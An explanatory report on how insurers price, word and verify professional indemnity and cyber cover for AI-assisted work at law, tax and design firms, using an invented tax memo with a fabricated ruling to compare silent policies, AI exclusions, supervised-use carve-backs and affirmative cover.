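# How insurers price and verify human review of AI outputs in professional firms

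## Why insurers care whether a person checked the AI's work

Lawyers, accountants, architects and consultants sell advice and documents that clients act on. If negligent work costs a client money, the client can claim against the firm, and the firm's professional indemnity insurance (called errors and omissions or professional liability insurance in the United States) covers that liability. Many of these firms now use artificial intelligence to research and draft part of what they sell, and they tell their insurers that a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. How often an insurer has to pay depends partly on whether that check takes place and how good it is, but the insurer can't observe either directly.

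### How much professional work now involves AI

Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* found that 74% of professionals use AI tools several times a week and 44% several times a day. The company, which sells such tools, surveyed 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields in March and April 2026. Firms themselves have adopted AI more slowly. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* found that 40% of organisations use generative AI (which produces text or images on request), up from 22% a year before. The share was 41% among law firms and 34% among tax firms.

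The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the gap between 74% and 40% is only suggestive. Unsanctioned use explains part of it, as 34% of professionals told Thomson Reuters that they use AI tools their organisation has not approved, in ways it cannot see. A managing partner may therefore sincerely assure an insurer that somebody reviews all AI output without knowing about much of that output.

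AI use has risen quickly in tax, law and architecture. O'Bannon (2026), in *Blue J and CPA.com Survey Finds AI Adoption Among Tax Firms*, reported that 60% of more than 1,000 American tax professionals use AI for tax research at least weekly, up from 33% in 2025. In law, the software company 8am found in its *2026 Legal Industry Report* that 69% of legal professionals use general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31%. The Law Gazette reported a figure of 89% for the UK and Ireland in 2026, from a survey by Clio, another legal software company, which asked more loosely about using AI "in some capacity". Only 7% of the clients Clio surveyed recalled their lawyer telling them about using AI. The lawyers Croft and Benz (2026), reviewing a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects, noted that 74% of British architecture practices use AI at least occasionally, up from 59% in 2025.

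Several of these numbers come from companies that sell AI products, and people who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the reported levels of use may be too high. The increases are harder to dismiss because they compare each survey with its previous edition. Written rules have lagged behind use. According to 8am, 43% of law firms have no AI policy, and O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AI Use in Accounting Firms Surges 78%* that 63% of the firms using AI lack a formal security or usage policy.

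### What the two kinds of insurance pay for

Negligence here means work that falls below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession. The traditional cases are human errors such as incorrect advice and missed deadlines, according to Actuarial Post's *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk*. In a survey by the broker Everywhen, 41% of businesses and professionals named AI mistakes as the biggest professional indemnity risk, and 35% named cyber risks.

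A professional indemnity policy pays the compensation that the firm owes and, usually, the cost of defending the claim, up to a limit. The firm pays the first part itself, which is called the excess (Americans say deductible or retention). With a limit of £2 million and an excess of £25,000, a £400,000 claim costs the firm £25,000 and the insurer £375,000. If the claim is £3 million, the insurer pays £2 million and the firm pays the remaining £1 million.

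Most of these policies are claims-made. The policy that pays is the one in force when the client makes the claim, or when the firm first warns the insurer that a claim is likely, not when the firm did the work. A claim over a memo written in 2026 can therefore fall under a 2029 policy. An underwriter who asks today how a firm reviews AI output is also covering the firm's work from earlier years, unless the policy excludes work done before a set date.

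Cyber insurance covers losses when computer systems or data are attacked or fail. Much of what it pays goes toward the firm's own losses, such as restoring systems, replacing income during an outage, and notifying people whose data has leaked. It can also cover claims by those people. Insurers often sell it together with technology errors and omissions cover, which protects technology suppliers against claims from customers.

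In January 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for businesses that underwrite at the Lloyd's of London market, published *Understanding AI Exposures*, a survey of its members. The survey used separate scenarios for professional indemnity and cyber cover. The professional indemnity scenario was "AI produces erroneous advice/service to clients, causing a loss". The cyber scenario was an AI malfunction that takes a system offline and interrupts the business. Bad tax advice from a tool that is running normally fits the professional indemnity scenario, because the advice is wrong but there has been no attack or outage.

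### A policy from proposal to renewal

A firm applies for cover by filling in a proposal form (called an application in the United States) with questions about its income, types of work, past claims and controls. A broker acting for the firm helps with the form and takes it to several insurers. At each insurer, an underwriter decides whether to accept the firm, on what terms and at what price. The firm's answers have legal consequences because the underwriter relies on them. In *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market*, the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) announced guidance with example questions about AI for underwriters to ask firms, and stressed the "fair presentation of risk".

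The underwriter then offers a quote. If the firm accepts, it receives a policy, normally for a year, and any endorsements, which are documents that change the policy's standard terms. An endorsement may add an exclusion, which removes a class of loss from cover. The insurer usually has its own insurer, called a reinsurer, which takes a share of its losses or the part above some threshold. If the reinsurer refuses to share AI losses, the insurer must either bear them alone or exclude them.

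When a client complains, the firm notifies the insurer, generally through the broker. The insurer's claims staff and lawyers ask for the file. This may be the first time anyone from the insurer looks closely at how the firm produced a particular piece of work. At renewal, the firm answers the insurer's questions again, and the underwriter takes any claims into account when setting new terms.

The insurer learns about review mainly from a general statement before the policy starts and from a claim file after something has gone wrong. These files are a skewed sample because a reviewer who catches an error prevents the claim, so no file records the catch.

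### One memo, three versions

A client asks a tax adviser whether selling one of its divisions will qualify for a tax relief. The adviser's AI tool drafts a memo concluding that it will, based on a tribunal ruling that the tool made up, including its name and date. The client sells the division, and the tax authority refuses the relief. The client, who could have arranged the sale differently, is £400,000 worse off and wants the adviser to cover the loss.

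The details are imaginary, but this kind of error is familiar. American courts have sanctioned lawyers over fabricated citations (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*), and Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of a government fee after invented references were found in one of its reports.

What happened between the draft and the client could have gone in any of these ways:

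| Version | What happened before the memo went out | What the firm's approval record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-error memo | A qualified colleague read it, looked up most of the authorities, corrected a date and missed the invented ruling | The colleague's name and approval |
| Unread memo | The same colleague approved it without opening it | The colleague's name and approval |
| Unreviewed memo | Software sent it straight to the client | No reviewer |

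The memo with the missed error had a real review, because a competent person examined it closely enough to find material errors and could change or reject it. The unread memo was rubber-stamped, meaning that someone recorded approval without an examination capable of finding material errors.

Both definitions depend on what the examination could have found, not what it found in one case. Real review sometimes fails, and a rubber stamp does no harm when the draft happens to be right. A partner who reads every line for tone and typing errors but never asks whether the rulings exist is not providing real review, because that reading has no real chance of catching this error. Real review also requires the power to stop the memo if the reviewer spots the problem.

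The client's loss is £400,000 in every version. Professional indemnity insurance exists to pay for carelessness, so carelessness alone does not take any of the three outside the cover. The versions differ in how often such claims arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm sends out 1,000 memos a year and that 20 of the drafts contain a material error. A reviewer who catches 15 of them lets 5 through. A reviewer who approves every draft without checking it lets all 20 through, the same as having no reviewer, but leaves approval records that look like the careful firm's.

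In its comments on the professional indemnity scenario, the Lloyd's Market Association compared relying on AI to relying on junior staff who prepare tax calculations or legal research, and suggested that the difference "might be a matter of scale". A junior who misremembers a ruling misleads their own clients, but a tool that keeps producing the same false ruling can mislead every client who asks a similar question. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera system in a factory, which can pass a whole defective production run and turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. If people check each memo rather than just sign it, the firm has many separate chances to notice the fault before claims accumulate.

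### What the firm sees and the insurer does not

A firm can check whether its reviewers actually review the AI's work by observing or testing them. The insurer relies on the firm's word, which creates two problems that economists call adverse selection and moral hazard.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A firm that pays only the first £25,000 of a £400,000 claim has less reason to have senior staff check the AI's work than a firm that would pay the full amount. Adverse selection arises before the sale. If the insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones and charges both the same, careless firms are undercharged for their risk, which gives careful firms reason to buy less cover or go elsewhere.

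Both effects are limited here. A professional who signs bad work risks discipline and lost clients as well as a claim, and 47% of the professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey said that the individual is ultimately responsible for an error in AI-assisted work. Some professions also make the insurance compulsory, as for solicitors in England and Wales, so careful firms cannot drop out, though they can look for an insurer that recognises their care.

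Firms also have a reason to limit checking, because they adopt AI largely to save time and real review uses up some of the time saved. The Lloyd's Market Association has observed that nobody can fully realise the benefits of AI if human supervisors must constantly oversee its output.

Its survey also suggests that insurers had little evidence to work with. Of the respondents who took the professional indemnity scenario, 89% judged firms' existing risk management adequate, but 33% said they did not know whether firms were adequately testing their AI. No more than 19 people answered on any one scenario, so the percentages are rough. The Association explained that insurers are "remote" from their customers' use of AI, collect little data on it when they underwrite, and lack claims data. The underwriters' confidence may turn out to be justified, but it was based on opinion when they answered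 in 2025.

### Silent AI

For most of this period insurers did not need a view on human review, because their policies did not mention AI. Silent AI is AI-related loss that a policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes. An older policy that covers negligent tax advice and does not mention software would probably pay for a loss caused by a ruling that AI invented, just as it would if an adviser had misread a real one. The law firm Fenwick described the same arrangement in cyber and technology errors and omissions policies, which came to cover AI because nobody had excluded it.

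When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may owe money for losses it never priced, and the firm cannot be sure of payment. Insurance News reported in 2026 on a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance had fully covered only a little over half of those claims. Snape reported that seven of 13 insurers specializing in cover for lawyers told the brokerage EPIC that AI-related claims had risen over the past year. In earlier rounds of the same survey, underwriters had worried about AI but had not seen claims.

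According to Lyons, insurers faced a similar problem with computers about twenty years ago, when they realised that ordinary property and casualty policies were covering hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. They excluded these risks and then sold cyber insurance separately. *Silent AI cover* (Wilhelm, 2025), an article from the law firm Kennedys, draws the same parallel for professional indemnity.

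The parallel is useful but limited. An insurer could exclude hacking from a property policy and still cover fire and flood. AI is harder to exclude from a professional's policy because it has become one of the ways professionals do the work the policy insures. With three-quarters of them using it every week, excluding all work involving AI would leave many firms with very little cover. Insurers therefore have a reason to look for a narrower way to limit cover, and requiring human oversight is an obvious candidate. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, wrote that some insurers have excluded AI outright, while others are considering cover and prices that depend on how well a company governs its use of AI.

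Wilhelm expected insurers to ask more about the process around an AI tool after a loss, to decide whether there was a "human error" that the policy might cover. The insurer can easily identify a human error in the missed-error memo and the unread memo, because a named colleague made it. For the unreviewed memo, the insurer has to look further back, to whoever decided that the software could write to clients on its own.

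## How policies treat AI output that nobody reviewed

Most professional indemnity policies still did not mention AI in May 2026, according to brokers in Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. Most firms' cover for unreviewed output therefore depends on terms that insurers wrote for human mistakes. Some policies exclude AI, and a few expressly cover it. Brokers and lawyers also report policies that restore cover when a person supervises the AI's work.

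### Arguments that need no exclusion

A firm that claims on a silent policy must first show that its claim fits the insuring clause, which sets out what the insurer pays for. In professional indemnity insurance, the clause usually covers clients' claims over negligent acts, errors or omissions in the firm's professional services. The insurer can then try to show that an exclusion applies. Most policies exclude dishonest or deliberately wrongful acts.

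ALPS, an American insurer of lawyers, has advised that lawyers' policies typically do not exclude negligence claims resulting from the use of generative AI, but that cover may depend on whether the lawyer's conduct meets the policy's definition of "professional services". The version on the Utah State Bar site adds, "Don't assume that it always will." This advice warns of what an insurer could argue and is not evidence that insurers have refused claims on this ground. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) reports that errors and omissions insurers are scrutinising AI-assisted professional services.

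An insurer could argue that the policy covers professional services, and that a service is professional only if someone applies trained judgement to it. On this argument, a colleague who approves a memo without reading it applies no judgement, so the client receives software output under the firm's name, which the policy does not insure.

Work probably doesn't have to involve judgement to count as a professional service. Policies usually define professional services by the kind of work and the capacity in which the firm does it, such as tax advice that a tax adviser gives for a fee. The amount of thought behind the advice bears on whether the firm was negligent. If thoughtless work fell outside the definition, an insurer could also refuse to pay when a solicitor signs a trainee's letter unread or a surveyor copies last year's valuation. Firms would then lose cover when they had been most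 negligent. Failing to check AI output also fits the words "error or omission".

The Lloyd's Market Association's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the International E&O Market* describes a British case in which a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The court reduced the legal team's costs by £7,000, and the judge said that using AI-invented cases without verifying them amounts to negligence. The judge was not interpreting an insurance policy, but if failing to check is negligence, a policy that covers negligence should normally cover it.

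An unreviewed memo is a harder case because nobody at the firm handled it. Professional liability policies typically insure the consequences of human errors, as DLA Piper (2024) noted, and coverage becomes more complex when an AI tool contributes to the error. According to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, most technology errors and omissions and general liability policies are written on the assumption that a human makes the decisions. They may not clearly cover a loss that a system causes without direct human input at the time.

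UK firms may already face this problem. According to Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025), professional indemnity policies typically do not cover claims that arise when an AI system gives false information directly to a customer. Lawyers attributed this to long-standing standard exclusions for cyber risk. The tax firm could argue that a person made a negligent decision to let the software write to clients. That is a reasonable argument about the insuring clause, but it does not remove any cyber exclusion in the policy.

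Firms can also make a person answerable for work that is mostly automated. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a law firm that uses AI to take small businesses through debt claims. The Lloyd's Market Association noted that the approval depended on named solicitors being accountable for the system's output, and that the regulator also checked the firm's insurance. An insurer would find it difficult to argue that Garfield's work is not a legal service.

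### Skipping the check on purpose

An insurer could accept that the unread memo was a professional service but argue that the colleague acted intentionally, since approving an unopened document is a deliberate act. The usual answer is that the colleague meant to save time, not to harm or deceive the client, and much ordinary negligence also involves deliberate shortcuts.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Fake It Till You Break It* (2023) describes a well-known American case in which a court fined two lawyers after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers said they had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, but the court found bad faith because they had consciously made false statements to it. The court also sanctioned the lawyer whose name was on the brief but who had done none of the research. An insurer that wanted to invoke a dishonesty exclusion would have a much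 stronger argument from the false statements than from the failure to check the cases.

The same reasoning applies to a memo that a colleague approved without reading. If the colleague only clicked "approve", the insurer can point to carelessness. If the approval record states that the colleague checked every authority, and the firm showed that statement to the client, the insurer can point to a lie. A memo with no reviewer contains no such statement, so on this one point a false record of review can leave the firm worse off than having no reviewer. Many policies limit the dishonesty exclusion by requiring a court to find dishonesty first and by continuing to cover partners who knew nothing about it.

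### A person missing an error, or a system failing

The Lloyd's Market Association observed that liability wordings do not distinguish claims involving generative AI from other claims. It advised underwriters to decide whether to cover losses from inaccurate output, and to draft any exclusion carefully. It suggested, for example, that an underwriter might cover "human failure in not detecting the error" but exclude a problem with the firm's own systems or software, which would generally belong under a cyber policy.

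Francis-Pike and colleagues state as settled practice that an underwriter will not cover a loss that results from a system issue. The Association had said only that an underwriter may be prepared to exclude such losses.

The distinction is also difficult to apply. An invented ruling in a client's memo usually involves both kinds of failure, since the tool made up the ruling and a person let it through. A clause that used the Association's words would have to specify which failure counts. Read literally, "not detecting the error" describes both a colleague who missed the ruling and one who never opened the memo. The insurer would then pay if the reviewer never opened the memo but refuse if the memo had no reviewer, although the firm took no more care in the first case. A firm could keep its cover by paying somebody to approve memos without reading them.

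The tax adviser's unreviewed memo might then have no cover, because the professional indemnity insurer would treat the invented ruling as a system problem and the cyber insurer would treat it as bad advice. A cyber policy generally covers losses from an attack or a malfunction, and the adviser's tool was running normally.

Some professional indemnity policies already contain broad cyber exclusions, which may treat an AI tool as part of the firm's computer systems. The Association thought such an exclusion might fail when use of the system is incidental to the professional service. A firm could more easily make that argument for a memo that a colleague read and signed than for one that the software wrote and sent, because in the first case the client was buying the colleague's advice.

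Whether AI output counts as a service or a product is also untested. The largest accountancy firms have built AI platforms, partly to license them to clients. If a client uses such a platform to draft its own tax memo, the Association asks whether product liability insurance would be better suited to cover any resulting loss.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion, clause by clause

The American insurer Berkley has avoided these distinctions by excluding AI altogether. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review, reproduces Berkley's endorsement and reports that the insurer intended it for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance. *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a guide for design firms from the broker Risk Specialty Group on WBOC, gives the endorsement's form number as PC 51380.

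The endorsement removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of the matters it lists. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the form.

| Part of the exclusion | What it removes from cover | Example at a tax firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, opening words | Actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone | The tool drafts the memo |
| 1(a) | Creating or spreading content with AI | The firm sends the memo to the client |
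| 1(b) | Failing to detect content that a third party made with AI | The adviser relies on figures that the client's bookkeeper generated with AI |
| 1(c) | Inadequate AI policies, procedures or training, or having none | The client alleges that nobody told staff to check citations |
| 1(d) | Breaching a duty about using, detecting or containing AI | The client alleges a duty to verify AI drafts |
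| 1(e) | Products or services with AI in them that the firm sells or uses | A research database's AI summary misstates a ruling |
| 1(f) | Promises that a chatbot makes | The website assistant tells a client that the relief applies |
| 2 | Statements about AI, including how the business uses it | The firm told clients that a person checks every draft |
| 3 | Breaking a law on AI or on disclosures about AI | The firm hides AI use that the law requires it to disclose |
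| 4 | Demands that the company investigate or respond to AI risks | A regulator orders an inquiry into the firm's tools |

The form makes no exception for output that a person reviewed, so a firm that checks every authority loses the same cover as one that checks none. The first item alone excludes all three versions of the tax memo.

The sub-items also list failures of human review as separate grounds for exclusion. Item 1(c) names "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training" about AI, and item 1(d) covers breaches of duties about its use and detection. A firm therefore cannot avoid the exclusion by arguing that the client's claim is about a colleague's poor checking rather than the AI. Under item 2, the firm could also lose cover for a client's claim that it had falsely promised human review.

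The scope of Berkley's form depends heavily on its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content, recommendations or decisions. The wording closely follows the definition in the EU's AI Act, quoted in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), but leaves out the Act's reference to systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy. An insurer could argue that a spam filter or a predictive search box meets Berkley's definition. Hunton's lawyers objected that the people who sell policies, buy them, handle claims and judge disputes are not AI engineers and will interpret the definition differently.

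In April 2026, Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, showed the Lloyd's Market Association's wordings forum a slide with a specimen "absolute exclusion" that repeats Berkley's text almost word for word. The main difference is that Berkley's separate items 3 and 4, on breaches of law and regulatory demands, are numbered 2(d) and 2(e) in the specimen, which makes them examples of "statements, disclosures, or representations". A breach of law is not a statement, so a firm could argue that the specimen excludes fewer regulatory claims than Berkley's form does. The slide shows that London underwriters have seen this text, but not whether any of them use it.

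### "Any use" exclusions and the meaning of "arising out of"

Insurance Insider US reports that Hamilton, another insurer, began putting broad AI exclusions in its professional liability forms as early as 2024. The WBOC guide calls Hamilton's clause a generative AI exclusion, but neither source quotes the wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion of this type, which it attributes only to "some insurers". The exclusion removes cover for any claim, wrongful act, damages or defence costs "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

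The clause that Dubose and Van Houten quote is narrower than Berkley's because it applies only to generative AI and only to the insured's own use of it. If a client's bookkeeper used AI to produce false figures and the adviser relied on them, Berkley's item 1(b) would exclude the claim, but the narrower clause would probably leave the adviser covered. Neither clause has an exception for human review.

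This exclusion goes further than Berkley's because it reaches claims with a looser connection to AI. American courts have generally read "arising out of" to require that the loss originate in the thing named, even if that thing is not the main or immediate cause. English courts have often accepted a similarly loose causal link. The exclusion will not automatically apply, however, because courts in both countries tend to resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer that wrote it.

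These subtleties hardly matter for the tax memo, because the tool invented the ruling, the memo relied on it, and the client sold the division because of the memo. Suppose instead that an adviser misread a real ruling, wrote the memo unaided and then used AI to shorten it. The loss did not originate in the AI, so the adviser has a good argument against an exclusion worded "arising out of", but a much weaker one against "in any way involving". Dubose and Van Houten emphasise the latter wording because it is easy to imagine claims with generative AI somewhere in the chain of events. They also describe AI exclusions as new and untested.

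### Why the standard American forms matter less here

The AI exclusions that have attracted the most attention come from the Insurance Services Office, the Verisk unit that drafts standard American policy forms. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional endorsements with January 2026 edition dates. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from a commercial general liability policy. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 (Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion*, 2025) applies to separate cover for products and completed work, and excludes only bodily injury and property damage.

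The tax client suffered none of these. Its £400,000 loss is purely financial, so a general liability policy would not normally have paid for it even without the endorsement. An architect's design error can injure people or damage a building, but general liability policies sold to design firms commonly exclude professional services already.

The forms matter more as a model for other policies. The WBOC guide reports that insurers are rewriting some errors and omissions forms to match them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin calling the forms "the spark of this AI exclusion boom". She had seen more insurers file with state regulators for permission to use them.

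*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all had put them into effect. Before the exclusion forms came out, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI liability cover, told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In August 2026, McMullin still regarded the filings as a step before adoption.

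### Insurers' reasons for and against broad exclusions

Brokers told Insurance Insider US that AI exclusions were not yet widespread in professional liability. They had seen broad ones on policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, and expected to see more. One underwriter had seen none for financial institutions, where insurers were still asking whether firms used AI only internally or in work that reached customers.

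Lyons considers exclusion a rational response to a risk that has little loss history and can produce many claims at once. Publicity about lawyers facing sanctions or discipline over invented content has probably added to the pressure on insurers to exclude the risk. Testudo had tracked 720 such incidents in the United States, with fines of up to $110,000. This count is a poor guide to what insurers will owe, because the fines are not client claims for compensation and many policies do not pay fines.

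A less obvious reason is that the professional's insurer may have to bear the whole loss. An insurer that pays a claim can normally pursue others who share the blame, but Testudo told Insurance Insider US that legal AI vendors use their contracts to pass liability to the firms that use their tools. If those terms hold, the insurer can't recover any of the loss from the vendor.

The case against broad exclusions has come mainly from brokers and from insurers that sell AI cover. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, an executive at the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and described claim activity to date as very limited. Nick Studer, another Marsh executive, said that where AI changes an existing risk, separating AI from the other causes of a loss will be impossible. Phillips, who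 works for the cyber insurer Coalition, said that a broad exclusion allows an insurer to deny a claim simply because an AI tool was involved, even when human error was the main cause.

Marsh represents insurance buyers and Coalition sells a competing product, so both stand to gain from the argument. Studer's point is still persuasive for professional firms. Once lawyers and accountants use AI in most of their research and drafting, an insurer applying an "any use" exclusion has to work out how each document was produced before it knows what it has insured. Insurers also have a commercial reason to avoid broad exclusions. A source at a large broker told Insurance Insider US that insurers did not want to damage client relationships with one before understanding what coverage it would remove.

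### Exclusions that depend on supervision

Under a carve-back for supervised use, an insurer keeps its exclusion for unsupervised or autonomous AI but restores cover for tools used under human oversight. The WBOC guide calls this "the most common negotiated outcome" when a design firm objects to an AI exclusion. According to the guide, firms are more likely to get a carve-back if they can show written AI policies, verification steps and sign-off by a licensed professional.

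This evidence is weak. The guide is marketing by a broker that negotiates such terms, and it quotes no carve-backs. It also states that Berkley's form names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E, but the text reproduced by Hunton's lawyers names no products. Francis-Pike and colleagues mention endorsements that restore AI cover "under specific, well-defined conditions", but they don't quote one either. No clause that makes cover depend on human review appears to be public, although American state regulators may hold some in their form filings. Such carve-backs probably exist, since policy terms are negotiable, but how common they are is unknown.

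The guide also predicts that most current policies will keep covering AI-assisted designs that a licensed professional reviews, verifies and stamps. It says disputes are more likely over work that AI mainly produced and that a firm passed on "with minimal human review". This is a broker's forecast of how insurers will behave, not a description of a term in any published policy.

Whether a carve-back restores cover would depend on its exact words. One might restore cover when "a qualified person reviewed the output before release", and another when the firm used AI "under human oversight". Both phrases are invented examples. The missed-error memo satisfies both wordings. The unread memo probably fails the review wording, because nobody examined that document, but it might meet the oversight wording if the firm had a genuine review system that one colleague ignored. The unreviewed memo fails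 the review wording, and it also fails the oversight wording unless monitoring the software from a distance counts as oversight.

The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but many courts then require the policyholder to prove an exception to it, so the firm would have to show that the review happened. Weak review makes a claim more likely under either kind of policy. The insurer still pays under a silent policy, but with a carve-back the firm can also lose its cover for that claim.

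A carve-back defeats part of the policy's purpose, because it protects a client whose adviser checked an AI-generated memo badly but may leave the client with an uninsured defendant if the adviser did not check it at all. Some professional regulators set minimum terms for compulsory insurance that could prevent this.

The WBOC guide reports that some insurers redefine "professional services" to leave out work that non-human systems produce, which can have a similar effect to an exclusion. The new definition would turn the disputed "no professional service" argument into an express term. It would probably leave the unreviewed memo uncovered, but it would not settle how much human work turns an AI draft into a person's advice.

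### Policies that expressly cover AI

Affirmative wordings state that the policy covers certain AI-related losses. Fenwick's *The End of Silent AI* found that insurers that clarify their position on AI more often exclude it than cover it. The approach may differ by country. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some UK insurers were adopting affirmative wordings across major commercial lines, while American insurers still focused on exclusions.

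Counterpart, which insures small American businesses, extended affirmative AI cover across its professional liability products in late 2025. According to Coverager's *Counterpart expands affirmative AI coverage for small businesses*, the cover is aimed at claims over AI-generated errors, misclassified risks, faulty recommendations and machine bias. That seems to include a claim against a consultant by a client who acted on a faulty AI recommendation.

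Coalition announced its own endorsements on December 2, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026). One confirms that technology errors and omissions insurance covers a business when a hallucination or other error in its AI output makes it liable to a customer of its technology services. Another applies to miscellaneous professional liability insurance, which is mostly for consultants and other occupations without a specialised policy of their own. Lawyers and accountants usually buy dedicated policies, so many of the firms whose AI errors have attracted attention would not benefit from this second endorsement.

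As reported, the Counterpart and Coalition wordings do not make cover conditional on human review. A policy that confirms cover for AI errors still has its other terms, so the insurer could invoke a dishonesty exclusion if a reviewer lied about checking. Otherwise, a firm that reviews AI output carefully appears to have the same cover as one that does not, and the insurer has to account for the difference before it sells the policy.

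### Cyber cover

Cyber insurers have added AI wording too, but mostly for other kinds of loss. Gangcuangco's *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement* reports that Coalition's first AI endorsement broadened the definition of a security failure or data breach to include incidents that AI triggers. The endorsement also covered fraudulent payment requests that use deepfakes. GARP (2025), an association for risk managers, reported that AXA XL had added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy, including liability cover for certain regulatory breaches. Coalition's December 2026 endorsements cover losses when criminals hijack a company's AI account and run up its bill.

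None of this pays for incorrect tax advice from a tool that nobody attacked. A firm with both kinds of insurance still has to find out which one would pay. Chubb, an insurer, tells businesses to ask this about customer losses caused by AI output, and to ask whether exclusions for automated decision-making apply. Such an exclusion could matter to a firm that lets its software send memos without human review.

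### Sublimits

Insurance Insider US found that some insurers are beginning to offer express AI cover with a sublimit, which caps payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. This can leave a firm with less cover than it had under a policy that did not mention AI. Suppose the tax adviser has a £2 million limit, a £25,000 excess and a hypothetical AI sublimit of £100,000. On the £400,000 claim, the insurer pays £100,000 and the adviser pays £300,000. If the policy had not mentioned AI and had covered the claim in full, the insurer would have paid £375,000 after the excess. A firm that asks its insurer for express AI cover should therefore compare the sublimit with the cover it probably already has.

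### The three memos under five wordings

The table assumes the same loss, limit and excess throughout, with no sublimit. The results are interpretations of the wordings, and no court has decided these cases. The carve-back is the invented version that applies only if a qualified person reviewed the output.

| Wording | Missed-error memo | Unread memo | Unreviewed memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Insurer probably pays £375,000 | Insurer probably pays £375,000, unless it proves dishonesty | Uncertain, especially if the policy has a broad cyber exclusion |
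| Absolute exclusion | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays nothing |
| "Any use" exclusion | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays nothing |
| Supervised-use carve-back | Insurer pays £375,000 | Insurer pays nothing if it learns that nobody read the memo | Insurer pays nothing |
| Affirmative | Insurer pays £375,000 | Insurer pays £375,000, unless it proves dishonesty | Insurer probably pays £375,000, if the cover extends to output that software sends on its own |

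Only the carve-back clearly distinguishes the memo whose reviewer missed an error from the memo that nobody read. The firm has the same approval record for both, so an insurer that relied on that record would pay a claim on either one.

Because most of these policies are claims-made, a firm that sends a memo under a silent policy in 2026 could face the claim in 2029 under a policy with an absolute exclusion. The WBOC guide suggests that a policy's retroactive date, the earliest date of work it covers, often preserves cover for older AI-assisted work. But that date only limits how old the work can be. A general exclusion in the 2029 policy would still remove cover for the claim unless the insurer had restricted the exclusion to new work. If the firm discovers the invented ruling while the 2026 policy is in force, it should notify the insurer then, so that any later claim falls under the silent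 wording.

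## What underwriters ask firms about human review

An underwriter choosing between these wordings needs some idea of whether anyone at the firm checks the AI's work, and much of that information comes from the proposal form. On published forms, insurers and brokers ask whether a firm uses AI or has a policy on it. Lawyers who advise insurers have suggested more searching questions, including who does the checking, but even full answers would not show how many errors the checking catches.

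### Questions on published forms

Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form*, which the broker uses to get quotes from insurers, includes the risk management question "Do you have a policy regarding AI and in particular Generative AI?" The firm ticks yes or no and adds "brief details" on its headed paper. Marsh does not ask how the firm reviews AI output, though the firm may describe this in its details.

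Marsh asks much more specific questions about other risks. It asks whether one person must set up a payment from client money and another must check it against the client's original bank details before the money moves. For property work under the Building Safety Act 2022, it asks how experienced and senior the supervisors are. An equally specific question about AI would be whether a second person must look up every authority cited in an AI-drafted memo before it goes out. Insurers probably ask more about property work because it has produced many claims, whereas they have few AI claims to learn from.

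In the May 2023 edition of its *Lawyers Professional Liability Application*, the American insurer AmTrust asks firms to tick the internal procedures they use. One box is for allowing AI software to draft documents, and a firm that ticks it must attach a description. Most of the other boxes are for good habits such as engagement letters and conflict checks, so it is unclear whether ticking the AI box counts for or against the firm. A firm that has never authorised AI can truthfully leave the box empty even if its staff use ChatGPT.

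Philadelphia Indemnity, another American insurer, has asked applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services, and whether they use generative AI to produce original content. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* criticised the insurer for not meaningfully defining AI. A consultant who drafts every report with a chatbot might answer "0%" to the revenue question, because clients pay for advice, not software.

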